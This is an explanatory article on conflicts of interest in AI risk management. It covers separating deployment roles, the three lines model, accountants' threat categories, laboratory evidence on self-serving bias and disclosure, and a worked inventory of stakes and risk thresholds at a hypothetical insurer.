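# Conflicts of interest in AI risk management: when those who gain from deployment judge its risks

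## Roles in a deployment decision and the auditor's idea of a conflict

A conflict of interest in artificial intelligence (AI) risk management exists when someone who judges an AI system's risks also gains if the system is deployed sooner or with fewer limits. The gain can be a bonus, meeting a sales target, a promotion or a better reputation within the organization. These conflicts occur at the few companies that build the largest AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and at the many more banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies that use such models. Auditors and bank supervisors have dealt with similar conflicts for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their fields.

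A constraint is anything that delays, limits or stops the use of an AI system, such as a test, a safeguard, a condition or a refusal. The beneficiary is the role or department that gains when there are fewer constraints. Being a beneficiary is not improper. For example, a claims manager with a backlog of 6,000 files should want a faster system. A conflict of interest arises when the beneficiary also decides which constraints apply and whether the system has met them.

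### The jobs between a proposal and routine use

Taking an AI system from first proposal to routine use involves seven jobs: building, testing, assessing risk, accepting risk, granting waivers, monitoring and checking. In a small company, two people may do all seven without noticing that the jobs are different.

At a hypothetical mid-sized insurer, the claims department wants an AI system to read household claims and recommend whether to pay each one. Engineers build it by choosing a model from an outside supplier, connecting it to the claims records and writing its instructions. Testers then run it on old claims for which the company knows the right answer, and find that it wrongly recommends refusal in one claim out of 200.

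That error rate is a test result. A risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe the harm from the system is, so the assessor also needs facts that no test produced. The insurer handles 40,000 household claims a year, so if staff follow every recommendation, about 200 customers a year will lose money the company owes them. Some will be unable to repair a roof, and many will never appeal. Somebody must then decide whether the company goes ahead on those terms or pays for a person to reread every refusal. Deciding to go ahead with the risk that remains is called risk acceptance. Unlike the assessor's estimate, which can be right or wrong, risk acceptance is a choice made on behalf of those customers.

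Suppose next that company policy requires a test on claims written in languages other than English, and the testers have not finished it by the launch date. A waiver is permission to go ahead although the system does not meet a stated requirement. Whoever can grant one can set aside any other constraint, so this small administrative power is one of the most important in the process. After launch, someone has to monitor the system, since the mix of claims changes and the supplier may update the model. Someone also has to check the other six jobs, including whether the tests took place as described, whether the person who accepted the risk had the authority to do so, and whether the waiver has expired.

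Official guidance draws several of the same distinctions. In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends as a best practice that the people who verify and validate a model be different from those who build and use it. Builders still test their own work, and the framework's *Appendix A* lists testing among the development tasks, but NIST recommends that other people check the model too. The civil-liberties organisation ACLU (2025) has posted a copy, possibly a draft, of US federal guidance that gives agencies separate tasks for "high-impact" AI: monitoring performance, overseeing compliance with the risk rules, and arranging an independent review before anyone accepts the risk.

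Monitoring is the job organisations most easily leave without an owner. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and risk staff, warns that many risk procedures rely on approval before deployment, although the risk continues long after launch. It says that when a system fails, boards ask who approved it, who was overseeing it and why people missed the warning signs. A company will struggle to answer these questions if it never separated the jobs.

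These jobs differ between developers and deployers. A developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous abilities and decides whether to release it. A deployer, such as the insurer, buys access to a finished model and decides where to use it, on whom, and with how much human supervision. In a public comment on a draft of NIST's framework, the Center for Inclusive Change objected that a single life cycle for both parties leaves out steps on the buyer's side. When a seller has designed a product without the buyer, the Center wrote, procurement, deployment, monitoring and incident handling look different for the buyer and involve different people. The purchase also introduces an outside conflict of interest, because the insurer learns much of what it knows about the model's faults from the company that sells it. The developer does not know how many of the insurer's customers fail to appeal.

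### When the person who deploys AI also governs it

A May article by the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2026) describes a pattern it reports seeing repeatedly in mid-sized companies. Leadership wants to move quickly and hires an "AI guru", a skilled practitioner, to build AI applications and prove their value. The applications work and the executives like the demonstrations. Then an executive reads about new regulation, or a client sends a security questionnaire with a request to describe the company's AI governance programme. The guru is the one person who knows the models, the data and the plans, so leadership asks them to write the programme.

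The guru produces what the company needs to get past the immediate hurdle: an inventory of AI systems, one pilot entry in the risk register, and a diagram or two for a slide deck. Pivot Point Security considers this rational and not malicious, since the company hired and often rewards the guru for speed. The problem becomes more serious when the same person or team goes on to operate and expand the systems, assess their risks, confirm that the controls work, and answer questions from regulators and clients. Pivot Point Security calls this self-attestation. The article's central claim is that governance is not real governance when it is "owned by the same role that gains from fewer constraints", lacks the authority to stop a project, or reports sideways instead of up.

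The claim is plausible, but its publisher has a stake in it. Pivot Point Security sells governance services, and it writes of the moment when the client's questionnaire arrives, "That is when we get the call." It suggests several remedies, including an independent review by an external party, which a consultancy can sell. The article doesn't count companies or make comparisons with firms that combined the roles and did well. Such firms would have little reason to call a consultant, so the article's writers would seldom meet them. Evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments that compare the judgements of people with and without a stake, or the records of industries that separated the roles long ago.

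Independent sources describe the same combination of roles in US federal agencies, on a much larger scale than in the mid-sized company. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new AI rules for the agencies, each of which must have a chief AI officer. ML Strategies (2025), a government-relations firm, lists the officers' duties as promoting the adoption of lower-risk AI, mitigating the risks of higher-impact AI and advising on AI spending. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, they must ensure compliance and champion their agency's AI strategy. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, described them as "change agents and AI advocates". They can also waive the risk requirements for high-impact AI, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement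 of AI*.

One officer thus promotes AI, oversees its risks and can excuse a system from the rules. To offset this, the budget office requires agencies to publish each waiver with a justification, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Auditors call this a compensating control, a substitute safeguard for when an organisation cannot, or will not, fully separate the duties. The federal rules show that governments, as well as hurried companies, combine these roles on purpose, but they don't show that the officers' judgement suffers.

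### A condition, not an accusation

To an auditor, a conflict of interest is a stake that could bias someone's professional judgement, whether or not it does. Auditors don't use the term to hint at dishonesty, as people do in ordinary speech. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict even if she would have ruled the same way without them. This definition is useful because a manager can declare a conflict without admitting wrongdoing, and an organisation can remove one without first proving that anyone's judgement went wrong.

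Accountants have the most developed version of this idea. The code of ethics published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) is based on the concept of a "threat", a circumstance that might compromise an accountant's compliance with principles such as objectivity. Threats arise from facts and circumstances, whatever the accountant's intentions, and IESBA notes that unconscious bias affects judgement as well as conscious bias. An accountant must identify each threat and evaluate it by asking whether a reasonable and informed third party, weighing the facts that the accountant knew or should have known, would probably reach the same conclusion. If the threat is too large, the accountant can remove the interest or relationship behind it, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or give up the task. IESBA adds that some threats can be addressed only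 by giving up the task.

The code contains five kinds of threat. The examples in the right-hand column transfer them to AI.

| Threat | Meaning in IESBA's code | Example with an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest improperly influences someone's judgement or behaviour | A product lead whose bonus depends on a March launch rates the harm from wrongful refusals as minor |
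| Self-review | Someone fails to evaluate properly an earlier piece of work, their own or a colleague's, on which a present judgement relies | The engineer who designed the tests writes the risk assessment and takes the test results as sound |
| Advocacy | Someone promotes the organisation's position so far that objectivity suffers | The head of AI, having told customers that the system is safe, drafts the reply to a client's questionnaire about its faults |
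| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes someone too sympathetic or too accepting | A risk reviewer who has sat with the product team for three years passes its fifth release on trust |
| Intimidation | Actual or perceived pressure deters someone from acting objectively | A tester finds a serious fault after the chief executive has announced the launch date, and records it as cosmetic |

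One circumstance can create several threats. The guru in the Pivot Point Security article faces at least three: being rewarded for speed, reviewing their own work, and having to present that work favorably to clients. Familiarity and intimidation can affect even people with no stake in the launch, so moving risk assessment to a separate reviewer solves only part of the problem. The accounting framework also fits AI imperfectly, because IESBA counts professional monitoring and disciplinary procedures among the conditions that affect how serious a threat is, and most people who assess AI risks belong to no profession that could discipline them.

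Segregation of duties is the accountants' standard protection against self-interest and self-review. It bars any one person from carrying out, approving and checking the same transaction or decision. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists it among the basic control activities.

Suppose a clerk enters a supplier's invoice for £4,800, the manager who ordered the goods approves it, and a third employee compares the bank statement with the ledger at the end of the month. If the clerk did all three jobs, he could invent a supplier, pay it and mark the books as correct. Even if he were honest, he could type £48,000 by mistake and miss the error when he checked the books a month later. With three people involved, a fraud needs accomplices, and two other people have a chance to catch a mistake.

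An AI deployment has the same structure, with building the system in place of entering the invoice and accepting its risks in place of approving the invoice. But it has no equivalent of the bank statement, a record that the clerk did not make and that another employee can use to check a payment. The person who checks a risk assessment often has only the builders' own tests to go on. A separate checker adds little unless they can run new tests or question the old ones.

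### The three lines model

Segregation of duties applies to single decisions. For whole organisations, risk managers use the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In the 2020 edition of the IIA's *Three Lines Model*, the first line provides products and services and manages their risks. The second line offers expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk. The third line is internal audit, whose staff are independent of management, test whether the controls work and report to the board. The lines are roles and need not match departments.

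The IIA replaced that edition on 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*, 2026). The core structure is unchanged, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary for an accounting firm.

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) assigned roles at an AI developer to the three lines. He placed the people who lead the work in the first line: research leads at a laboratory or product managers at a large technology company, and above them a single executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientist. He advised against sharing that final responsibility between executives because sharing dilutes it. In the second line he placed the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team, provided that it only advises. If that team is responsible for ensuring compliance,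 it belongs to the first line. He argued against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams because in practice they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

Schuett sees the third line as a source of information for outside directors, who work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. These directors need an ally inside the company who does not report to those executives. In 2022 the large technology companies had internal audit teams that often neglected AI's risks to society, and the smaller laboratories usually had none.

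The model allows a guru to build systems and help assess their risks, but the guru's word cannot be the only assurance that the board or a client receives. In the 2020 edition, the IIA expressly allowed first- and second-line roles to be combined, even in one person, and conceded that the second line is never fully independent of management. It is stricter about the third line. Internal auditors may not give assurance on an activity that they run or recently ran, so a qualified third party has to do it. Pivot Point Security therefore goes too far when it asserts that self-governance fails "every meaningful framework test".

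Organisations often blur even the boundary between the second and third lines. The Internal Audit Foundation's *Collaboration Without Compromise* surveyed more than 3,000 audit and risk professionals in late 2025. Of these, 72% said their organisation uses the three lines model to define second- and third-line roles, and 32% said their head of internal audit also has second-line duties, most commonly the company-wide risk programme. The IIA does not forbid this overlap but asks for safeguards.

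Critics doubt that the categories make much difference. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that almost any department, from finance to production supervisors, qualifies as second line under the 2026 definition, and asks which board decision the model would change. He presents this breadth as new, although the 2020 edition already defined the second line by expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. His criticism holds for both versions, because a company can call its AI team's risk work "second line" without changing who does it or what they gain.

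Schuett collected older objections, mostly from banking. First-line staff often had incentives to choose profit over lower risk. Second-line staff sat too close to the profit-seekers and took on their attitudes, or lacked the skill to challenge them, and did not always realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. Several layers of control can also leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge. He still thought the model worth adopting, but acknowledged that he had found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany, covered only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the survey did not count actual losses.

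## How a stake in release changes a judgement of risk

Separating the jobs in a deployment takes time and adds to the salary bill, so an organisation needs a reason to think it improves decisions. A stake in the launch can make a manager willing to run a larger risk than the customers who bear it would choose, or it can make the risk look smaller to the manager than it is. In the second case, the manager is sincere and would give the same estimate of the risk in private.

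Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when wanting a particular conclusion affects how someone reasons, and self-serving bias when people's judgements favour their own interests. The main experiments concern lawsuits, company valuations and health research. None involved AI, so their results apply to AI risk assessment only as far as it resembles those tasks.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

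Kunda (1990) reviewed this research in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* and proposed that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They look for reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the answer only if they find enough of them. But the wish biases their search by affecting which facts and rules come to mind. They do not notice this, or realise that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind.

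Suppose a product lead at the insurer wants a March launch. When a colleague asks how risky the claims system is, she remembers two earlier systems that went live without trouble. The head of complaints, who dreads the launch, remembers a pricing tool the company had to withdraw. Both memories are accurate, and neither person feels that they are choosing which cases to recall.

People also hold evidence they dislike to a higher standard. In a 1987 experiment by Kunda, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described serious health risks. In a later experiment by Kunda and B. R. Sherman, people read about a study linking caffeine to the course of a serious disease. Those for whom the result was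 bad news listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated them as less sound. They could still tell the stronger parts of the study from the weaker ones, so their criticisms were not foolish. A product team that receives a bad test result may likewise raise reasonable doubts about the test but never raise them about a good result.

Ambiguity also lets people reach the answer they want. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) recounts a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. In another study, one person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants had to say what someone who worked ten hours deserved. Paying by the hour would give $35.71 and paying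 both people equally would give $25, and a fair-minded person could defend either answer. Participants said $35.24 on average when they had worked the longer shift themselves, and $30.29 when the other person had.

Critics in the 1970s argued that these findings could be explained without a motive. Smokers, for example, were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have thought smoking safer before they read it. Kunda accepted that many of the studies were open to this objection, but noted that the few researchers who tried to rule out the effect of earlier beliefs got similar results. If AI engineers rate their own system as safe because they know it well, rather than because they gain from its release, an outsider who rates it as dangerous may know less, and replacing the engineers would make the assessment worse.

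### Litigants who read the same file

Experimenters can control for earlier beliefs by assigning stakes at random. Babcock and colleagues did this with a lawsuit in which a plaintiff claims $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They paired up 98 business students and made one student in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned money or course marks if the guess was close. The pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without one.

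The students' guesses of the judge's award favoured the side they had been randomly assigned, even though they had a reason to guess accurately. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that only read the file and bargained, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a gap about 70% as large as the award, and 35% of these pairs never settled. Among all 49 pairs, the gap averaged $6,562 in those that settled and $41,800 in those that did not.

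In an earlier experiment using the same group's method, some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew beforehand settled less often, which suggests that the bias arises as people read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) concluded in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that it comes from selective evaluation of information. If so, an assessor who joins the launch team before reading the test results will interpret them differently from one who joins after reading them.

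Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements were again rarer when people knew their side before reading, and a self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop. But the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian comparison, which measures how far new data should shift belief between rival hypotheses, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. The researchers attributed this result to the smaller effect in their tightly controlled laboratory and judged the replication a success. The replication supports the direction of the original finding but leaves its size uncertain, so a gap of 70% is not a sound basis for planning an organisation.

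People's judgements can also favour their assigned role even when they cannot influence the result. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues, who told participants that a judge had already decided the case. After reading the evidence, participants gave their own verdicts, which tended to favour their assigned roles.

### Auditors and hired advisers

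A risk assessor, like an auditor, usually gives an opinion on work that somebody else wants approved. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on people in this position.

The first experiment involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms, with an average of five years in the job. Each read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company buys a losing football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. It pays $200 million and records the $212 million difference as an asset called goodwill. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company.

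Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Their own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The difference of eight percentage points in approvals is modest, but it came from a few words in a questionnaire, with no real client and no fee at risk. All the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and before starting they signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias". They may therefore have been more suspicious than other auditors. They rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, whereas real audits usually end in approval.

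The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone read the same material about a company, and the agents advised their clients on its price. Each agent also wrote an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. Agents were instructed to make this estimate impartial, and they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the value set by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' value was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million.

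The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third experiment, Moore and colleagues let agents bet on their own accuracy, and 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Only 25% of all the agents had estimates that close.

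Pay had less effect than the researchers expected. In the second experiment, some agents earned a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a reward that the client could choose to give afterwards. These arrangements made no significant difference to agents' private estimates, but they did affect what agents told their clients. Agents hoping for a reward were much less likely to endorse the client's valuation unchanged, and most of their suggested changes pushed it further in the client's favour. In the third experiment, every agent earned a flat $9, and sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). The gap did not differ significantly between agents who had chatted with their client and agents who had never met them.

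These experiments could have missed an effect of money on judgement. Each spread 56 agents over six conditions, or about nine people in each, which is too few to detect a moderate effect, and the sums were a few dollars. The results do show that people can become biased without a bonus. An insurer that pays its risk assessor a flat salary but has her report to the product lead has probably removed only the smaller part of the problem.

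Moore and colleagues also considered another explanation, that the agents may have kept their private estimates close to their public advice to look consistent, without believing those estimates. They argued that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly, and that people often come to believe what they have said in public. A head of AI who has told customers that a system is safe is in the same position when he later assesses it.

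Four years earlier, the same three researchers and a co-author had tried to explain how auditors come to accept this. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) presents "moral seduction", a theory of why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

### What happens after someone discloses a stake

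Disclosure is a common response to a conflict of interest, partly because it takes little effort. The insurer's product lead could state on the first page of the risk assessment that she will receive a bonus for a March launch, and leave readers to take that into account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. People generally did not discount a biased adviser's advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's interest. Advisers could also become more biased after disclosing, because they felt morally licensed to push their own interest once they had warned the listener, and because expecting the listener to discount their advice gave them a strategic reason to exaggerate. In follow-up studies of the same two mechanisms, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011)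 again concluded that disclosure can harm the people it is supposed to protect.

Other laboratory experiments have reached different results, and some suggest that features of real life, such as feedback, sanctions and professional norms, soften the harmful effects (Cain and Banker, 2020, *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*). Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain had a stake in this argument because he was defending his own earlier findings. It still fits AI risk assessment well, because a reader can more easily discount a known liar than a competent engineer who believes what she writes.

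In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested the effect of disclosing conflicts of interest in a market where advisers had a reputation to protect. The advisers gave clients information about the value of jars of coins and had an interest in making one particular jar seem valuable. Deck and Tracy concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. An in-house risk assessor rarely has a competitor, and her client is often her own employer, so most companies cannot rely on competition to protect them from biased advice.

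Disclosing conflicts is still useful, because a company has to know who has a stake in release before it can give the assessment to somebody else. But it is a mistake to let the person with the stake go on assessing the system just because they have disclosed the conflict.

### Evidence from people at work

Evidence from real jobs is harder to interpret because people choose their jobs. Spamann (2024) cites research showing that practising lawyers' predictions about their own cases lean towards their own side. He also reports an objection by Eigen and Listokin that lawyers choose which side to work for, so a lawyer may favour her side because she already agreed with it.

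The same difficulty affects AI companies. People who think AI is fairly safe are more willing to join a company that builds it, so optimism among its staff does not prove that their salaries or shares caused it. The company's risk assessments will be too optimistic whether staff arrived with that view or formed it because of their pay, but the two causes need different remedies. Changing how people are paid would not correct a view they held before they joined, while bringing in assessors with other views might.

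Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving views of fairness in a field study of contract negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. These negotiators were experienced, which suggests that the bias isn't limited to students in unfamiliar roles. Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would cure it. A lawyer would have to lose many cases by more than she expected before concluding that her predictions were at fault, and she could blame the judges instead. An AI risk assessor gets even less correction, since most systems never fail badly enough to test her estimate.

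### Why AI risk estimates leave so much room

Kunda argues that wanting a conclusion can shift a judgement only as far as the evidence allows. An AI risk assessment usually leaves more room for this than a judgement of whether a bridge has failed, because the assessment contains several numbers and labels that reasonable people could set differently.

Serious failures are rare, so an assessor has few of them to count. Suppose the insurer's testers got their error rate of one in 200 by running 1,000 old claims through the system, which wrongly recommended refusing five. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%. For 40,000 claims a year, that means between 65 and roughly 465 customers would lose money the company owes them. If the product lead writes "around 100" and the head of complaints writes "around 400", both estimates are consistent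 with the test.

Assessors also have room for judgement when tests find no failures. If none occur in 1,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, a figure statisticians get by dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, 40,000 claims a year would produce about 120 failures. For a harm that has never happened, such as a disaster caused by a more capable model than any yet released, an assessor has no past rate to use and must rely on arguments about how it could happen.

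Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. If a tester spends two days trying to get dangerous instructions out of a model and fails, a more patient or more skilled person might still succeed. A tester who hopes for a clean result can find good reasons to stop early. Kunda and Rasyid Sanitioso found something similar when they asked people how many athletic contests they would need to watch before predicting the final rankings. Only participants who expected watching to be hard work relied on the idea that several contests predict much better than one, which allowed them to settle for a small number. Kunda cautioned that these participants might have searched harder for a rule without searching in a biased way.

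Thresholds are also open to argument. A policy might forbid release if the system could cause "material harm" to customers. The product lead can say that a wrongful refusal is not material because the customer can appeal, and the head of complaints can reply that many never do. Professionals tend to be lenient when a rule applies to them. Carnegie Mellon University reports research in which physicians and financial planners each judged conflict-of-interest policies with a bias in favour of their own field. A company that fixes its threshold in writing before the tests begin removes one opportunity for such leniency.

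One advantage AI has over lawsuits and audits is that a company can run the same test again on the same model. It can give the same results to an engineer on the launch team and to someone with no part in the launch, and have each write down an estimate of the risk before they talk. One comparison would prove little, since the two people may differ in knowledge. But if the launch team gives the lower estimate in eleven out of twelve launches, the company has evidence about its own staff that published experiments can't provide.

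### What reduces the bias

Warning people about self-serving bias does very little to reduce it. In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, they told litigants about the bias, and neither the bias nor the settlement rate changed. The litigants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias either, in the lawsuit or in the E-Settle experiments, though the rewards were small. These results are discouraging for companies that use an annual training course to manage conflicts of interest.

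A more specific exercise worked far better. In the other 23 pairs of the 1997 lawsuit experiment, each student had to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses averaged $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the pairs that did not do the exercise, and 96% settled, compared with 65%. In other experiments, having people give reasons why they might be wrong has also reduced overconfidence and hindsight bias. But the instructions also told students that judges' rulings often turn out worse than litigants expect, so some may have changed their guesses because the experimenters hinted that they should. In their replication, Hippel and Hoeppner studied the effect of when people learned their role and did not test this exercise.

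Before seeing the test results, the insurer's product lead could write down the three most likely ways the claims system could hurt customers. This takes an hour. It may become a formality by the fifth launch, and an experiment might not run long enough to show that.

Having to explain a judgement can also help, if people know they will have to do so before they see the evidence. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their views to others thought more carefully and made fewer of several common mistakes. In a simulated murder trial run by Philip Tetlock, for instance, they were less biased towards the evidence they read first. Telling people after they had read the evidence, but before they gave a judgement, had no effect. A release committee that first questions an assessor after she has read the results may therefore get a more polished defence of the same view.

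An assessor who has to explain a judgement to someone with a known preference tends to shift it towards that preference. Moore and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock on how this kind of accountability strengthens bias. Having to answer to the product lead would probably make the insurer's assessments worse. It is better for assessors to explain their judgements to people who want an accurate answer and have not said which answer they hope for.

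Organisations can hold an assessor accountable for how she reached her estimate (the process) or for whether things went well afterwards (the outcome). The participants who expected to justify their views faced something close to process accountability. Judging by outcomes has an additional weakness in AI. If an assessor approves ten systems that each have a 2% chance of failing seriously, there is an 82% chance that none will fail and she will look competent, however little she tested them. Before the launch, someone can check what she tested and where she stopped.

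More thinking does not always improve a judgement. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions paid more attention to irrelevant details and made worse predictions. Time pressure strengthened several of the mistakes that careful thinking reduces. A demand for detailed reasons the night before a launch is therefore unlikely to produce better reasons.

Moore and colleagues suggested that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate the conflict. Their results make this plausible, but their experiments did not test it directly because every agent had a client. The closest equivalent to a neutral assessor was the panel of professors whose valuation served as the benchmark.

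The evidence that listing weaknesses and announcing accountability early help, and that disclosure can do harm, comes from laboratory experiments in which people held their roles briefly and risked small sums or a course grade. Participants in the E-Settle experiments could not be imprisoned for a fraudulent valuation, and some economists argue that lawsuits and reputation keep real professionals honest. Moore and colleagues doubted that these pressures would cancel out the bias. Pleasing a client or manager brings an immediate reward, while punishment for a bad opinion is uncertain and may come years later.

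## Finding out who gains from fewer constraints

An inventory of stakes lists what each person with a say in a release would gain or lose from it. Job titles don't reliably show this. A risk reviewer may hold more shares than the product lead, and a sales director who never attends release meetings may have promised a customer the launch date.

### Building the inventory

The first step is to list everyone who can influence a release decision, including people who don't sign off on it. One way is to review the company's last release and ask who could have changed the result. At the insurer, that includes the executive who approved the claims system, the person who chose the tests, the manager who decided how many weeks the testers had, and anyone who edited the risk assessment before the committee read it. It also includes any lawyer who advised that a wrongful refusal was not "material harm",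 and the supplier's engineer if the committee relied on her word.

The next step is to record seven things about each person.

| Entry | What to write down | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | The amount that depends on the release or its date, and when the company pays it | Payroll and the bonus plan |
| Targets | Every goal that a delay would put at risk | The person's written objectives |
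| Equity | Shares, options and future share awards in the company, its suppliers and its rivals, and when the person can sell them | The share register and the person's own declaration |
| Promotion path | What people who won promotion from this job had done | Recent promotion decisions |
| Budget | Staff and money that depend on the system going live | Next year's budget |
| Line manager | Who appraises the person and sets their pay, and what that manager gains | The organisation chart and appraisal forms |
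| Likely next employer | Where the last few holders of the job went | Personnel records |

The last entry relies on past job moves because few people will tell their employer where they hope to work next. If three of the insurer's last four AI risk reviewers left to join the company that supplies its model, the current reviewer has a reason not to offend that company.

The inventory contains sensitive information about pay and careers, so someone not involved in the launch, such as the company secretary or the head of internal audit, should keep it. For a company with one AI system and a dozen people involved, it may fit on two pages.

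Departments need their own entries because their interests remain when their staff change. A research department may want credit for being first, and the computing power that success brings. Sales staff earn commission on contracts that start at launch. Public policy staff who have told legislators that the company's systems are safe would find a pessimistic risk assessment awkward. A safety department can have stakes in both directions, since its budget may grow if systems look dangerous, but revenue from releases pays its salaries.

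A department can have a stake in deployment even when nobody's pay depends on it. Suppose the insurer's finance department has already cut 30 claims handlers from next year's budget because it expects the new system to do their work. The claims department then cannot cope with a delay, even if none of its managers will get a bonus for the launch.

### How likely a failure each person would accept

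The entries become more useful when the company applies them to a particular decision. Suppose the insurer wants to replace its recommendation system with a claims agent, software that pays or refuses claims on its own. Releasing the agent now instead of after three months of testing would gain the company $300,000. The testing would prevent one kind of failure that would cost the company $10 million.

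If the probability of that failure is *p*, releasing now costs the company *p* × $10 million on average. That is less than the $300,000 gain only if *p* is below 3% ($300,000 / $10 million). Dividing the gain by the possible loss gives the threshold for anyone else who stands to gain or lose from the release.

| Whose interest | Gain from releasing now | Loss after a failure | Release pays if the probability is below |
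|---|---|---|---|
| Head of AI | $60,000 bonus for meeting the date | $400,000 in pay and future earnings | 15% |
| The insurer | $300,000 | $10 million | 3% |
| Society | $300,000 | $50 million, including $40 million of harm to outsiders | 0.6% |
| Reviewer | Nothing | Any loss at all, such as blame | 0% |

If the probability of failure is 8%, then on average the head of AI gains $28,000 by releasing now, while the company loses $500,000. Even if he estimates the risk perfectly, he could still make the wrong decision for his employer. His stake might also lead him to underestimate the risk, as the experiments on self-serving bias suggest, which would make him even more likely to release too early.

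His threshold also depends on where he is likely to work next. If there is an even chance that he will have left before the failure comes to light, and that nobody will hold it against him, his expected loss falls to $200,000 and his threshold doubles to 30%. The $400,000 figure is a guess, but even if he stood to lose $800,000, his threshold would be 7.5%, more than double the company's.

The company's interest also differs from society's. At a failure probability of 1%, the insurer gains $200,000 on average by releasing now, and outsiders lose $400,000. Perfectly aligning the staff's interests with the company's would not change this, but a court could change it by making the insurer pay the whole $50 million. Society's threshold of 0.6% assumes that outsiders gain nothing from an earlier release. If faster payments were worth $200,000 to claimants, the threshold would rise to 1%.

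A reviewer who gains nothing from release has the opposite bias to the head of AI. She takes some of the blame for a failure and gets no credit for a successful launch, so her own interests favor refusing every release. At a failure probability of 0.1%, releasing now would leave society $250,000 better off on average, but she would still lose by agreeing. In practice she is more likely to keep asking for more tests than to refuse outright. Companies that assume an independent reviewer is neutral will overlook this bias. Her estimate of the probability may be the best available, but the company should hesitate to let her alone decide how much risk is acceptable.

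These thresholds describe financial interests and do not predict what anyone will do. A head of AI who worries about families with damaged roofs will refuse well below 15%, and a reviewer may take pride in the systems she helped launch.

### Shares and pay at AI developers

At the companies that build frontier models, an employee's largest stake is often equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The total equaled 46.2% of the company's revenue, compared with 14.6% at Alphabet and 5.9% at Meta, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The average doesn't show how much went to safety staff.

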